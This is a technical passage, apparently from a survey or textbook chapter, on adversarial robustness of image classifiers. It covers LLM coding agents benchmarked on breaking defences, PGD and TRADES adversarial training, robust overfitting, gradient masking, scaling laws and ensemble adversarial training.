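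Language-model agents, which can read code, write programs and run them, have fewer such limits. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well these agents break defences. It contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unperturbed images. A perfect score may be impossible because some of the defences are adversarially trained models. Mądry and colleagues' network would survive AutoAttack, which leaves it with 44.0% accuracy, slightly more than half its clean accuracy (43.6%).

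General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then divided the work into four tasks: run the model on an image, make the whole computation differentiable, take one FGSM step to check that the gradient is useful, and extend this to PGD. The best agent on real code in March 2025, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first task for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

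Most failures came before any attack began, when the agent struggled to run unfamiliar code or to find a smooth substitute for a non-differentiable step. In one case, its substitute gradient returned the sum of the input pixels, which was non-zero but useless. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow. When masked gradients made PGD fail, the agent never found the right fix.

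Progress was quick. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and a combination of agents broke 37%. The combination broke 87% of the simplified defences. The gap suggests that the agents struggled more with messy code than with the attacks themselves. These figures are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

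An agent is already worth trying as a way to test a defence, because early runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. If the agent breaks the defence and a separate check confirms that the perturbations are within the allowed size, the defence's claim has failed. If the agent doesn't succeed, a person still has to design an attack, especially since the agent may have got stuck on the code.

Other tools speed up the routine steps. Talluri's toolkit checks a model for masked gradients before running computationally intensive attacks. Of the configurations it flagged, 92% did have masked gradients, but that figure doesn't show how many masked models it missed. The toolkit also includes a fast score based on how well a network separates the classes internally. This score ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a reported rank correlation of at least 0.81, which means the two put about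 nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. The score can help a designer choose between candidates, but it can't support a claim of robustness because it doesn't involve an attack.

Attacks also keep improving. *SDM* (2026) describes a white-box attack that succeeds more often than earlier ones with similar computation, so today's robust accuracies may fall again even if the defences don't change. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents wrote new attack algorithms that beat the best existing ones, though on language models rather than image classifiers.

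## Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples that are regenerated as the network learns. It was one of only two defences to withstand Athalye and colleagues' attacks in 2018, and the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench still use it. The core loop takes about ten lines of code. Choosing the settings is harder, because a bad choice can produce a network that withstands the attack used in training but fails against others.

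### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. If the maximum is small for some image, no attack can fool the network on that image with an allowed perturbation. PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low training loss shows that the network resists PGD, but not that it resists stronger attacks.

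To lower the maximum, the trainer needs to know how it changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the trainer can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and compute the ordinary gradient there. A step against this gradient lowers the maximum. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss has kinks and PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

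### The training loop

In the pseudocode below, K is the number of attack steps, α is the attack's step size, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update.

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    delta = random values between -epsilon and +epsilon
    repeat K times:
        g = gradient of L(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to the image
        delta = delta + alpha * sign(g)
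        clip delta to the range -epsilon to +epsilon
        clip x + delta to the range 0 to 1
    h = gradient of L(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to theta
    theta = theta - eta * h
```

The attack runs again for every batch because examples made against earlier weights may no longer fool the network. Each image gets a new random starting point each time it appears in training, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times within a batch.

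Bartoldson and colleagues measured compute in forward passes, meaning single runs of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes as much compute as about three forward passes, one to run the network and two to compute the gradient for the weights. An attack step takes about two, because it needs only the gradient for the image. Ten attack steps and one weight update therefore take about 23, nearly eight times as much compute as an ordinary training step.

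### TRADES

The most widely used variation comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a network's errors under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}} = R_{\text{natural}} + R_{\text{boundary}}$$

The natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attack can push across the boundary between two classes. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under 20-step PGD.

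TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big)}_{\text{accuracy}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)}_{\text{stability}}$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's class probabilities differ between x and the attacked image x′. This stability term doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. The weight β (1/λ in the paper) controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability.

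Suppose there are only two classes, and two networks give these probabilities for "horse" on a picture of a horse:

| Network | Before the attack | After the attack | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| B | 70% | 65% | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The confident network A has the lower loss when β is 1. Raising β to 6 makes training strongly favour B, whose predictions are less confident but hardly change under attack.

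TRADES also changes the loop by starting the attack from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise. The divergence between an image and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient at the original image is also zero and PGD would never move away from it.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, at several values of β and tested it on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD:

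| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β from 1 to 3 increases robust accuracy by five points and lowers clean accuracy by three. Going from 3 to 5 adds only one more point of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another two. Values of 5 or 6 became common anyway, but the best setting depends on the network and the data. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other, with 50 million generated images. It did best at a β of 3, and raising β to 6 lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

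### Choosing the settings

The usual values below are for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

| Setting | Usual value | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 10 | High accuracy under the training attack, close to zero under a longer one | Slower training with no gain |
| Step size | 2/255 | Accuracy drops sharply when the tester uses larger steps | The attack's loss jumps about instead of rising |
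| Epsilon | 8/255 | Robust accuracy is poor at the budget that matters | Clean accuracy falls steeply |
| Network size | Tens to hundreds of millions of weights | The network gives every image the same label | The same computation would do more good spent on data |
| Training length | Until validation accuracy under attack peaks | Robust accuracy is still rising | Robust accuracy falls while the training loss improves |

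**Attack steps.** Training with a single attack step takes the least compute, but it can leave the network with no robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 that scored 84.9% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. At 4/255, the same method kept 61.6%, so one step can be enough for small perturbations. Newer one-step methods are more robust at 8/255. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, with no collapse in four runs. Only a multi-step method did better in its comparison.

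Most recent work uses ten steps. Mądry and colleagues found that the attack's loss levels off after a few steps, so a longer attack adds little. Going from ten steps to twenty would nearly double the computation, from 23 forward passes to 43.

The **step size** must be large enough for the attack to cross the allowed range. A pixel value that starts at the lower edge of the budget, 8 units below the original, is 16 units from the upper edge. Ten steps of 2 cover 20 units, which is enough, but the seven steps of 2 used by Mądry and colleagues cover 14, which is just short in the worst case. Ten steps of 0.5 would cover only 5, so the network would train against a much weaker attack than the budget allows. If the steps are very large, the attack jumps between the edges and can't reach a good point in between.

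Attacking the finished network with more steps than the training attack used is a quick check on both settings. A modest drop in accuracy is normal. Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, lost four points between seven steps and twenty. A drop to nearly zero means the training attack was too weak.

**Epsilon.** The default is to train at the budget that the defence has to withstand. A larger budget makes the problem harder and lowers clean accuracy. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the best one-step method had a clean accuracy of 89.0% when trained at 2/255, 85.7% at 4/255 and 79.8% at 8/255. Its AutoAttack accuracies at the same budgets were 76.1%, 62.1% and 42.4%. A large training budget can also make labels wrong. In preliminary tests, Bartoldson and colleagues found that training attacks, like test attacks, can produce images that no longer fit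 their labels.

**Network size.** A robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary than an ordinary one, because it has to correctly classify every image in a box around each example. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class, although the same networks learned well when trained on ordinary images. Making the network larger steadily lowered the loss on adversarial examples.

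But a smaller network is sometimes a better use of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet, the standard convolutional network in this field, with 79 million weights. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, while an earlier record-holder with 267 million weights had reached 70.69% with the same amount of training computation. The smaller network could train on more images with that computation, and it also takes less than a third as much computation to run.

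### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image networks usually keep improving, or at least don't get worse, when they train for longer. Adversarially trained ones often do get worse, as Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed by repeating Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training. Accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.) It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the training images kept improving. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting, and found it on every dataset they tried:

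| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES suffers from it too. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, its accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%.

Stopping training at the right time improved robustness at least as much as the TRADES loss did, which suggested that the field had made less progress than it seemed. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, but the TRADES figure came from a network saved near its peak. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its own peak, it reached 57.7% under the same attack. TRADES remains popular, partly because β gives the designer direct control over the trade-off.

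The simplest remedy is to hold back some training images, attack them with PGD after every epoch, and keep the version of the network that does best on them. A thousand images are enough. Rice and colleagues compared this with other standard remedies on a small network:

| Remedy | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% (version kept) |
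| Penalty on the sum of the weights' sizes (l1) | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on the squared weights (l2) | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout, which masks a patch of each image | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images clearly raised peak robust accuracy. They also made robust accuracy swing widely from one epoch to the next, so early stopping still mattered. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't help, as they spread the decline over more epochs and gave a lower peak than a sudden cut. A larger network improved both the peak and the final score, but the gap between them remained.

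Another common remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, shifts both the training images and the network's weights in harmful directions, so that training favours solutions that tolerate both changes. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists its accuracy as 50.1% under AutoAttack and 81.1% on clean images, again for a small network trained only on CIFAR-10.

Robust overfitting seems to shrink a great deal with enough data. Wu and colleagues used no early stopping and kept the last version of each network. On a mix of real and generated images, extending training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5%. Holding back a thousand images for validation is still worthwhile, since it uses little data and the trainer would otherwise not know when robust accuracy starts to fall.

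### When TRADES masks gradients

Choosing the best version by its accuracy under PGD has a weakness of its own: it rewards networks that fool PGD. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes produces such networks. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 twice with identical settings and different random seeds:

| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
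|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The network with masked gradients has only half the robust accuracy of the other, although it does better on clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD. The black-box Square Attack lowers its accuracy by over 16 points more than white-box PGD does, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

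Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if PGD accuracy exceeded Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. The risk depended heavily on β and on the batch size, the number of images per weight update:

| β | CIFAR-100, batch 128 | CIFAR-100, batch 256 | CIFAR-100, batch 512 | CIFAR-10, batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |
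| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 |

All these runs used a learning rate of 0.1. Lowering it to 0.01 removed the masking at a β of 3 but not at a β of 1. Cutting the learning rate partway through training, as most recipes do, didn't remove it at a β of 1 either. All three such runs on CIFAR-100 were masked, averaging 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

The stability term is the likely cause. TRADES uses an attack to increase the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, then trains the network to reduce it. Training can do this by making the network stable, or by making its loss surface so jagged that ten gradient steps rarely find a perturbation that changes the outputs much. In the masked runs, accuracy on the attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is working.

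To catch this during training, Li and colleagues track a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Write g for the gradient of the loss at the attacked image x′, and x for the original:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 - \langle x' - x,\; g\rangle$$

This is how much more the attack could raise the loss if the loss were linear from x′ onward. It is zero when every pixel value that affects the loss is already at the edge of its allowed range, on the side that raises the loss. A high value means that PGD stopped before it converged.

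If the average is too high after an epoch, their method rejects that version of the network and adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise moves the weights out of the jagged region. With this fix, runs that would have averaged 12.9% under AutoAttack averaged 20.0%, about the same as normal runs. Adversarial weight perturbation didn't solve the problem.

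The danger on CIFAR-10 looks small at the usual settings, though six runs per setting can't rule it out. The robust accuracies in the low-β rows of the TRADES paper's sweep may be slightly too high, since they were measured with PGD alone. Running Square Attack on a few hundred validation images before choosing a version takes little compute and would expose the failure.

### From 47% to 75%

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by about 28 points since 2018. The AutoAttack figures for 2019 and 2020 come from RobustBench rows that Nicholas Carlini reproduced online.

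| Year | What was new | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 47.0% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | PGD, 20 steps |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.7% | 59.5% | AutoAttack |
| 2020 | Extra images and weight perturbation | 88.3% | 60.0% | AutoAttack |
| 2023 | Generated images, redesigned WideResNet | 93.3% | 71.1% | AutoAttack |
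| 2024 | More and better generated images | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
| 2025 | Vision transformer, longer training | 95.8% | 75.0% | AutoAttack |

The accuracies in the first two rows would be lower under AutoAttack, which reduces the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to about 44%, so the true gain is a little larger than the table shows.

The 2025 result comes from Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer, which reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy. It trained for 10,000 epochs, or roughly 43 hours at their reported speed on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. It leads the 2024 model by 1.3 points. With 10,000 test images, sampling error can move each score by nearly a point, so the ranking of these two models is less certain than the long-term trend.

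The network type may matter less than the title of Wu and colleagues' paper suggests. Their smaller vision transformer scored 71.3% after 2,000 epochs, while Bartoldson and colleagues' 79-million-weight WideResNet scored 71.6% using more computation. The record came mostly from training a larger network for five times as long. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, was also decisive. With SGD, the usual optimiser for WideResNets, the vision transformer reached only 75% even on clean images, so Wu and colleagues used a newer optimiser, Lion.

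No higher figure has held up in 2026. In April, RobustBench's leaderboard ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, at 73.71%. It also listed 75.28% for a model using MeanSparse, a step that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Bunzel's survey gives that figure as the best, but an attack using BPDA lowers it to 73.10%, slightly below the figure for the network the model was built on. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey from October, still describes Bartoldson and colleagues' 74% as the state of the art and doesn't count the vision transformer.

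Progress has been slow without extra images or much larger networks. In 2026, the small networks in *Robust Alignment* and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* both scored about 50% under AutoAttack.

### Generated training images

The rise from 60% to 71% came mainly from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new images resembling their training set. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can produce millions more, each for a chosen class. RobustBench counts this as using no extra data, because the diffusion model has seen only the standard training set. A small network trained with 100 million such images scores 58.5% on the leaderboard, about eight points above similar networks trained on real images alone.

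Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in each batch, using their smaller vision transformer, 1,000 epochs and a pool of 50 million generated images:

| Share generated | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 73.5% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

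Using generated images for a fifth of the training set gives half the gain, and the differences between proportions above 80% are too small to mean much. Real images are hardly necessary for training the classifier once the generator has learned from them. Bartoldson and colleagues found the same with a WideResNet trained only on generated images, which reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The 17-point gain looks larger than it is for two reasons. The test used PGD, which gives higher scores than AutoAttack, although this affects every row. More importantly, the network in the first row was trained on the same 50,000 images 1,000 times without early stopping, so it probably had robust overfitting. Stopping training when the network peaked would have narrowed the gap by an unknown amount.

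Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses their internal representations to guide the classifier. It reports gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with between zero and 50 million generated images.

### Scaling laws

If more data and larger networks help, a natural plan is to keep adding both. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this could go. They carried out more than 200 training runs with WideResNets of 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on test images. For a perfect generator, whose images follow the same distribution as real ones, it is:

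$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they get, and it is higher with a worse generator.

According to the fit, when the generated images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times more computation, the network should be roughly nine times larger and the dataset roughly eleven times larger. A designer who wants a network that takes less computation to run can halve its size and compensate with about 10% more training computation. Bartoldson and colleagues followed the fit and raised the record from 71.1% to 73.7%, using 500 million training samples. Their full recipe is a reasonable default: TRADES with a β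 of 5, ten attack steps of 2/255, slightly softened labels and a running average of the weights.

The long-range forecast is much less encouraging. Reaching human-level robustness, estimated at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ floating-point operations, roughly a billion times the computation behind the paper's best model. That is about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of 2024. Beyond that point, robustness would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data.

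The human figure comes from the panel that classified the attacked images. The 727 images the panel judged invalid make up 7.3% of the whole test set and 28% of the images on which the attack succeeded. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the panel assigned the same wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human score from 90.5% to 96.5%. Some of the network's apparent shortfall from perfect robustness is therefore an artefact of the test, but the network still scores 17 points below the human estimate.

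The forecast and the panel agree strikingly closely, but this is weak confirmation. The panel was small, and the images were built to fool a network rather than people. The forecast extrapolates a curve across nine orders of magnitude of computation and relies on a second fitted curve to convert loss into accuracy.

Later results fit the predicted slow growth. The best published score has risen by 1.3 points since 2024, and that gain required a different kind of network and a very long training run. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar pattern across 36 vision models, most of them much larger and trained in other ways. Ten times more data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. They concluded that data quality, architecture and training objective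 matter more than size alone. *Lipschitz Thinking* repeats the 10³⁰ estimate without testing it, and no model has come close enough to 90% to show whether the ceiling exists. The formula also describes WideResNets trained with one particular recipe, so a better method could change the forecast.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without mentioning what an ordinary network would score. Bunzel worked out the difference for the 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 l-infinity track in July 2026:

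| Comparison | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 98 models, against the best ordinary classifier (99.5%) | 12.0 points |
| The ten most robust models, against the same classifier | 5.9 points |
| 96 models, against an ordinary network of the same or a similar design | 7.6 points |
| 41 models, against an ordinary network of exactly the same design | 7.9 points |

The 12-point figure is the accuracy someone would give up by choosing a robust model over the best alternative. It overstates the loss from adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary classifier also has a better design. The matched comparisons give a closer estimate, but they probably understate the loss for recent models. Those models trained on millions of generated images, while the ordinary networks they are matched with trained only on the real ones, so the extra data offsets part of the accuracy lost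 to adversarial training.

The worst model in the survey loses 54.8 points of accuracy. The best loses only 4.3, because it combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer, which the survey doesn't include, is 3.7 points below the best ordinary classifier.

The TRADES paper gives an example in which some loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Points lie on a line and their label switches every ε, so a perfectly accurate classifier has no robustness, while one that gives every point the same label is right half the time with or without an attack. CIFAR-10 is different, since Yang and colleagues found its classes far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle. Recent models lose less clean accuracy, which suggests that much of the loss comes from too little data and imperfect training. Someone who has to deploy a model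 today can realistically expect to lose 4 to 6 points at 8/255, in return for correct answers on about three-quarters of attacked images.

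## Training on adversarial examples made on other models

Using one attack step instead of ten cuts the computation for adversarial training by more than three-quarters, but it can leave the network with no robustness. The two main remedies researchers have tried are generating some of the training examples on other, fixed networks and starting the single step from a random point.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

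Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to the training objective. One-step training minimises the loss at the FGSM image, x_FGSM, instead of the highest loss within the budget. That loss can be low for two different reasons:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0 \quad\text{(robust)}$$

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{(degenerate)}$$

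FGSM fails at the robust minimum because no allowed perturbation is harmful. It also fails at the degenerate minimum, where harmful perturbations exist but the gradient at the original image doesn't lead to them. Because the weights determine the gradient as well as the prediction, training can reduce the loss by weakening the attack.

A small ripple in the loss around each image is enough to make FGSM fail. Suppose that raising one pixel value by 8 would fool the network, but the loss dips slightly over the first unit. The gradient at the image then points the other way, so FGSM lowers the value by 8 and misses the adversarial example.

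Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already trained Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, on a one-step attack at budgets of up to 16/256, about four times the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Their attack, Step-LL, is a version of FGSM that moves towards the class the network considers least likely. Tramèr and colleagues compared this network with an ordinary Inception v3:

| Measurement | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
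|---|---|---|
| Loss from the one-step attack, as a share of the loss from an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error under the white-box one-step attack | 69.6% | 26.6% |

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. After adversarial training, the similarity between the single-step perturbation and the one found by a longer attack was close to 0. The single-step attack failed because the gradient pointed in a useless direction. The loss surface wasn't flat, since the gradient had grown.

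Transfer attacks confirmed the gradient masking. One-step examples made on a different network, Inception v4, raised the adversarially trained network's error to 36.3%, almost ten percentage points higher than its error on examples made with its own gradients. Examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weak against other networks. Inception v4's error was 31.1% on these examples, compared with 39.2% on examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker examples, which is worse than learning to resist only that attack.

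### The R+FGSM attack

If the ripple lies close to the original image, an attacker can step off it before computing the gradient. R+FGSM does this with a random first move of size α:

$$x' = x + \alpha \operatorname{sign}(z), \quad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Tramèr and colleagues set α to half of epsilon. With an epsilon of 16, each pixel value first moves 8 up or down at random, then 8 in the direction of the gradient at the new point. The two moves cancel when they go in opposite directions, so roughly half of the values end up unchanged. With Step-LL as the second move, the attack still raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%.

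Two ordinary gradient steps reached only 58.3%. For this network, a random direction was a better first step than the gradient. On the ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps did better than the randomised attack, as expected.

Training on R+FGSM examples didn't protect against PGD at first. A network trained this way on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, correctly classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of images attacked with 20-step PGD.

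### Ensemble adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues instead took part of the attack out of the network's control. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train a few networks in the ordinary way and freeze their weights.
2. For each batch, pick a source at random, either one of the fixed networks or the network in training.
3. Make one-step adversarial examples on that source and use them to replace half of the batch, keeping the true labels.
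4. Update only the network in training.
5. Test it on examples from networks that played no part in training.

This training produces a single network, unlike an ensemble, which combines several networks' predictions by averaging or voting. Because the source models are fixed, changes to the new network's weights do not affect the strength of the examples, which often transfer to it.

The designer can compute the fixed networks' gradients once for the whole training set, so with three fixed networks, only about one batch in four needs a fresh attack. However, training took longer to converge. Inception v3 needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for one-step adversarial training, partly because the examples were harder and the batches were smaller.

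Tramèr and colleagues also derived a bound on the loss that a future attack A* can cause, given training attacks A:

$$R(h, A^*) \;\le\; \hat R(h, A) + \operatorname{disc}(A, A^*) + \text{terms that vanish with more data}$$

Here h is the trained network, R is its average loss under the future attack and R̂ is its average training loss. The discrepancy term, disc, is small if the order of networks by robustness is similar under the future attack and the training attacks. Nobody can measure disc for an attack that doesn't exist yet, so the bound shows what the method relies on but doesn't guarantee protection.

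### Results on ImageNet and MNIST

For the ImageNet tests, Tramèr and colleagues made transfer examples on Inception v4 and two ResNets, none of which had served as training sources. They used one-step attacks, R+FGSM-style attacks and iterative attacks including PGD, all at 16/256. The last column gives the error under the most damaging transfer attack:

| Network and training | Clean error | White-box one-step error | Worst transfer error |
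|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

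The best network's worst transfer error was less than 7 points above its clean error. Adding a third fixed source model to Inception v3's training lowered the transfer error by only 0.6 points and raised the white-box error by 13 points. Making the training examples on other models therefore mattered much more than using many of those models.

Ensemble adversarial training gave little protection against R+FGSM-style and iterative white-box attacks. Error rates were about the same as for one-step adversarial training, at roughly 65% for Inception v3 under the randomised R+FGSM-style attack.

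On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained four small networks, A to D, at a budget of 0.3. The errors below are for white-box FGSM and for the worst of 12 transfer attacks:

| Network | FGSM, one-step training | FGSM, three fixed sources | Transfer, one-step training | Transfer, one fixed source | Transfer, three fixed sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2% | 5.4% | 10.8% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| B | 11.6% | 14.0% | 8.9% | 6.8% | 8.8% |
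| C | 3.7% | 3.6% | 29.3% | 17.2% | 14.5% |
| D | 25.5% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 38.6% | 29.8% |

Training on adversarial examples made on fixed source models helped models A and C most. Model B gained little because it already dropped a fifth of the input pixels at random during training, which varied the attack. Model D did worse with one fixed source model than with none.

These digits are also an easy test. Only 6% of an average image's pixels have values between 0.2 and 0.8, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes most perturbations of 0.3. With rounding, a network trained without adversarial examples had an error of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterative attack.

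The method had its best-known success in a 2017 competition at the machine-learning conference NIPS. Attackers submitted programs that made adversarial examples without querying the defences, and each defence was scored by its average accuracy across all attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3% to the runner-up's 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy images, and the model classified 97.9% of them correctly when they were not attacked.

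Tramèr and colleagues then published the network, and most of the top entries in the final round built on it. The winner also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%. Another entry, which randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. Average accuracy across attacks is a poor measure of a defence if the attacker can choose the strongest attack.

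### Stronger transfer attacks

In the original tests, iterative attacks transferred worse than FGSM, so a defence could look strong without facing a good transfer attack. Attackers soon improved their methods by adding momentum to the gradient steps and varying the image at each step. *Skip Connections Matter* (2020) describes an attack that exploits the shortcuts in a ResNet, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged. It shrinks the gradient through the layers so that more of the total gradient comes from the shortcuts. The resulting examples transfer much better.

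This attack cut the best ensemble-trained ImageNet network to 22% accuracy at 16/255. The same network had kept 73% accuracy at almost the same budget under the worst transfer attack in the original tests. In an April 2020 update to their paper, Tramèr and colleagues reported that ensemble adversarial training still helped somewhat, but that multi-step adversarial training had superseded it. By then, researchers could train ImageNet networks on multi-step attacks, which also gave some white-box robustness.

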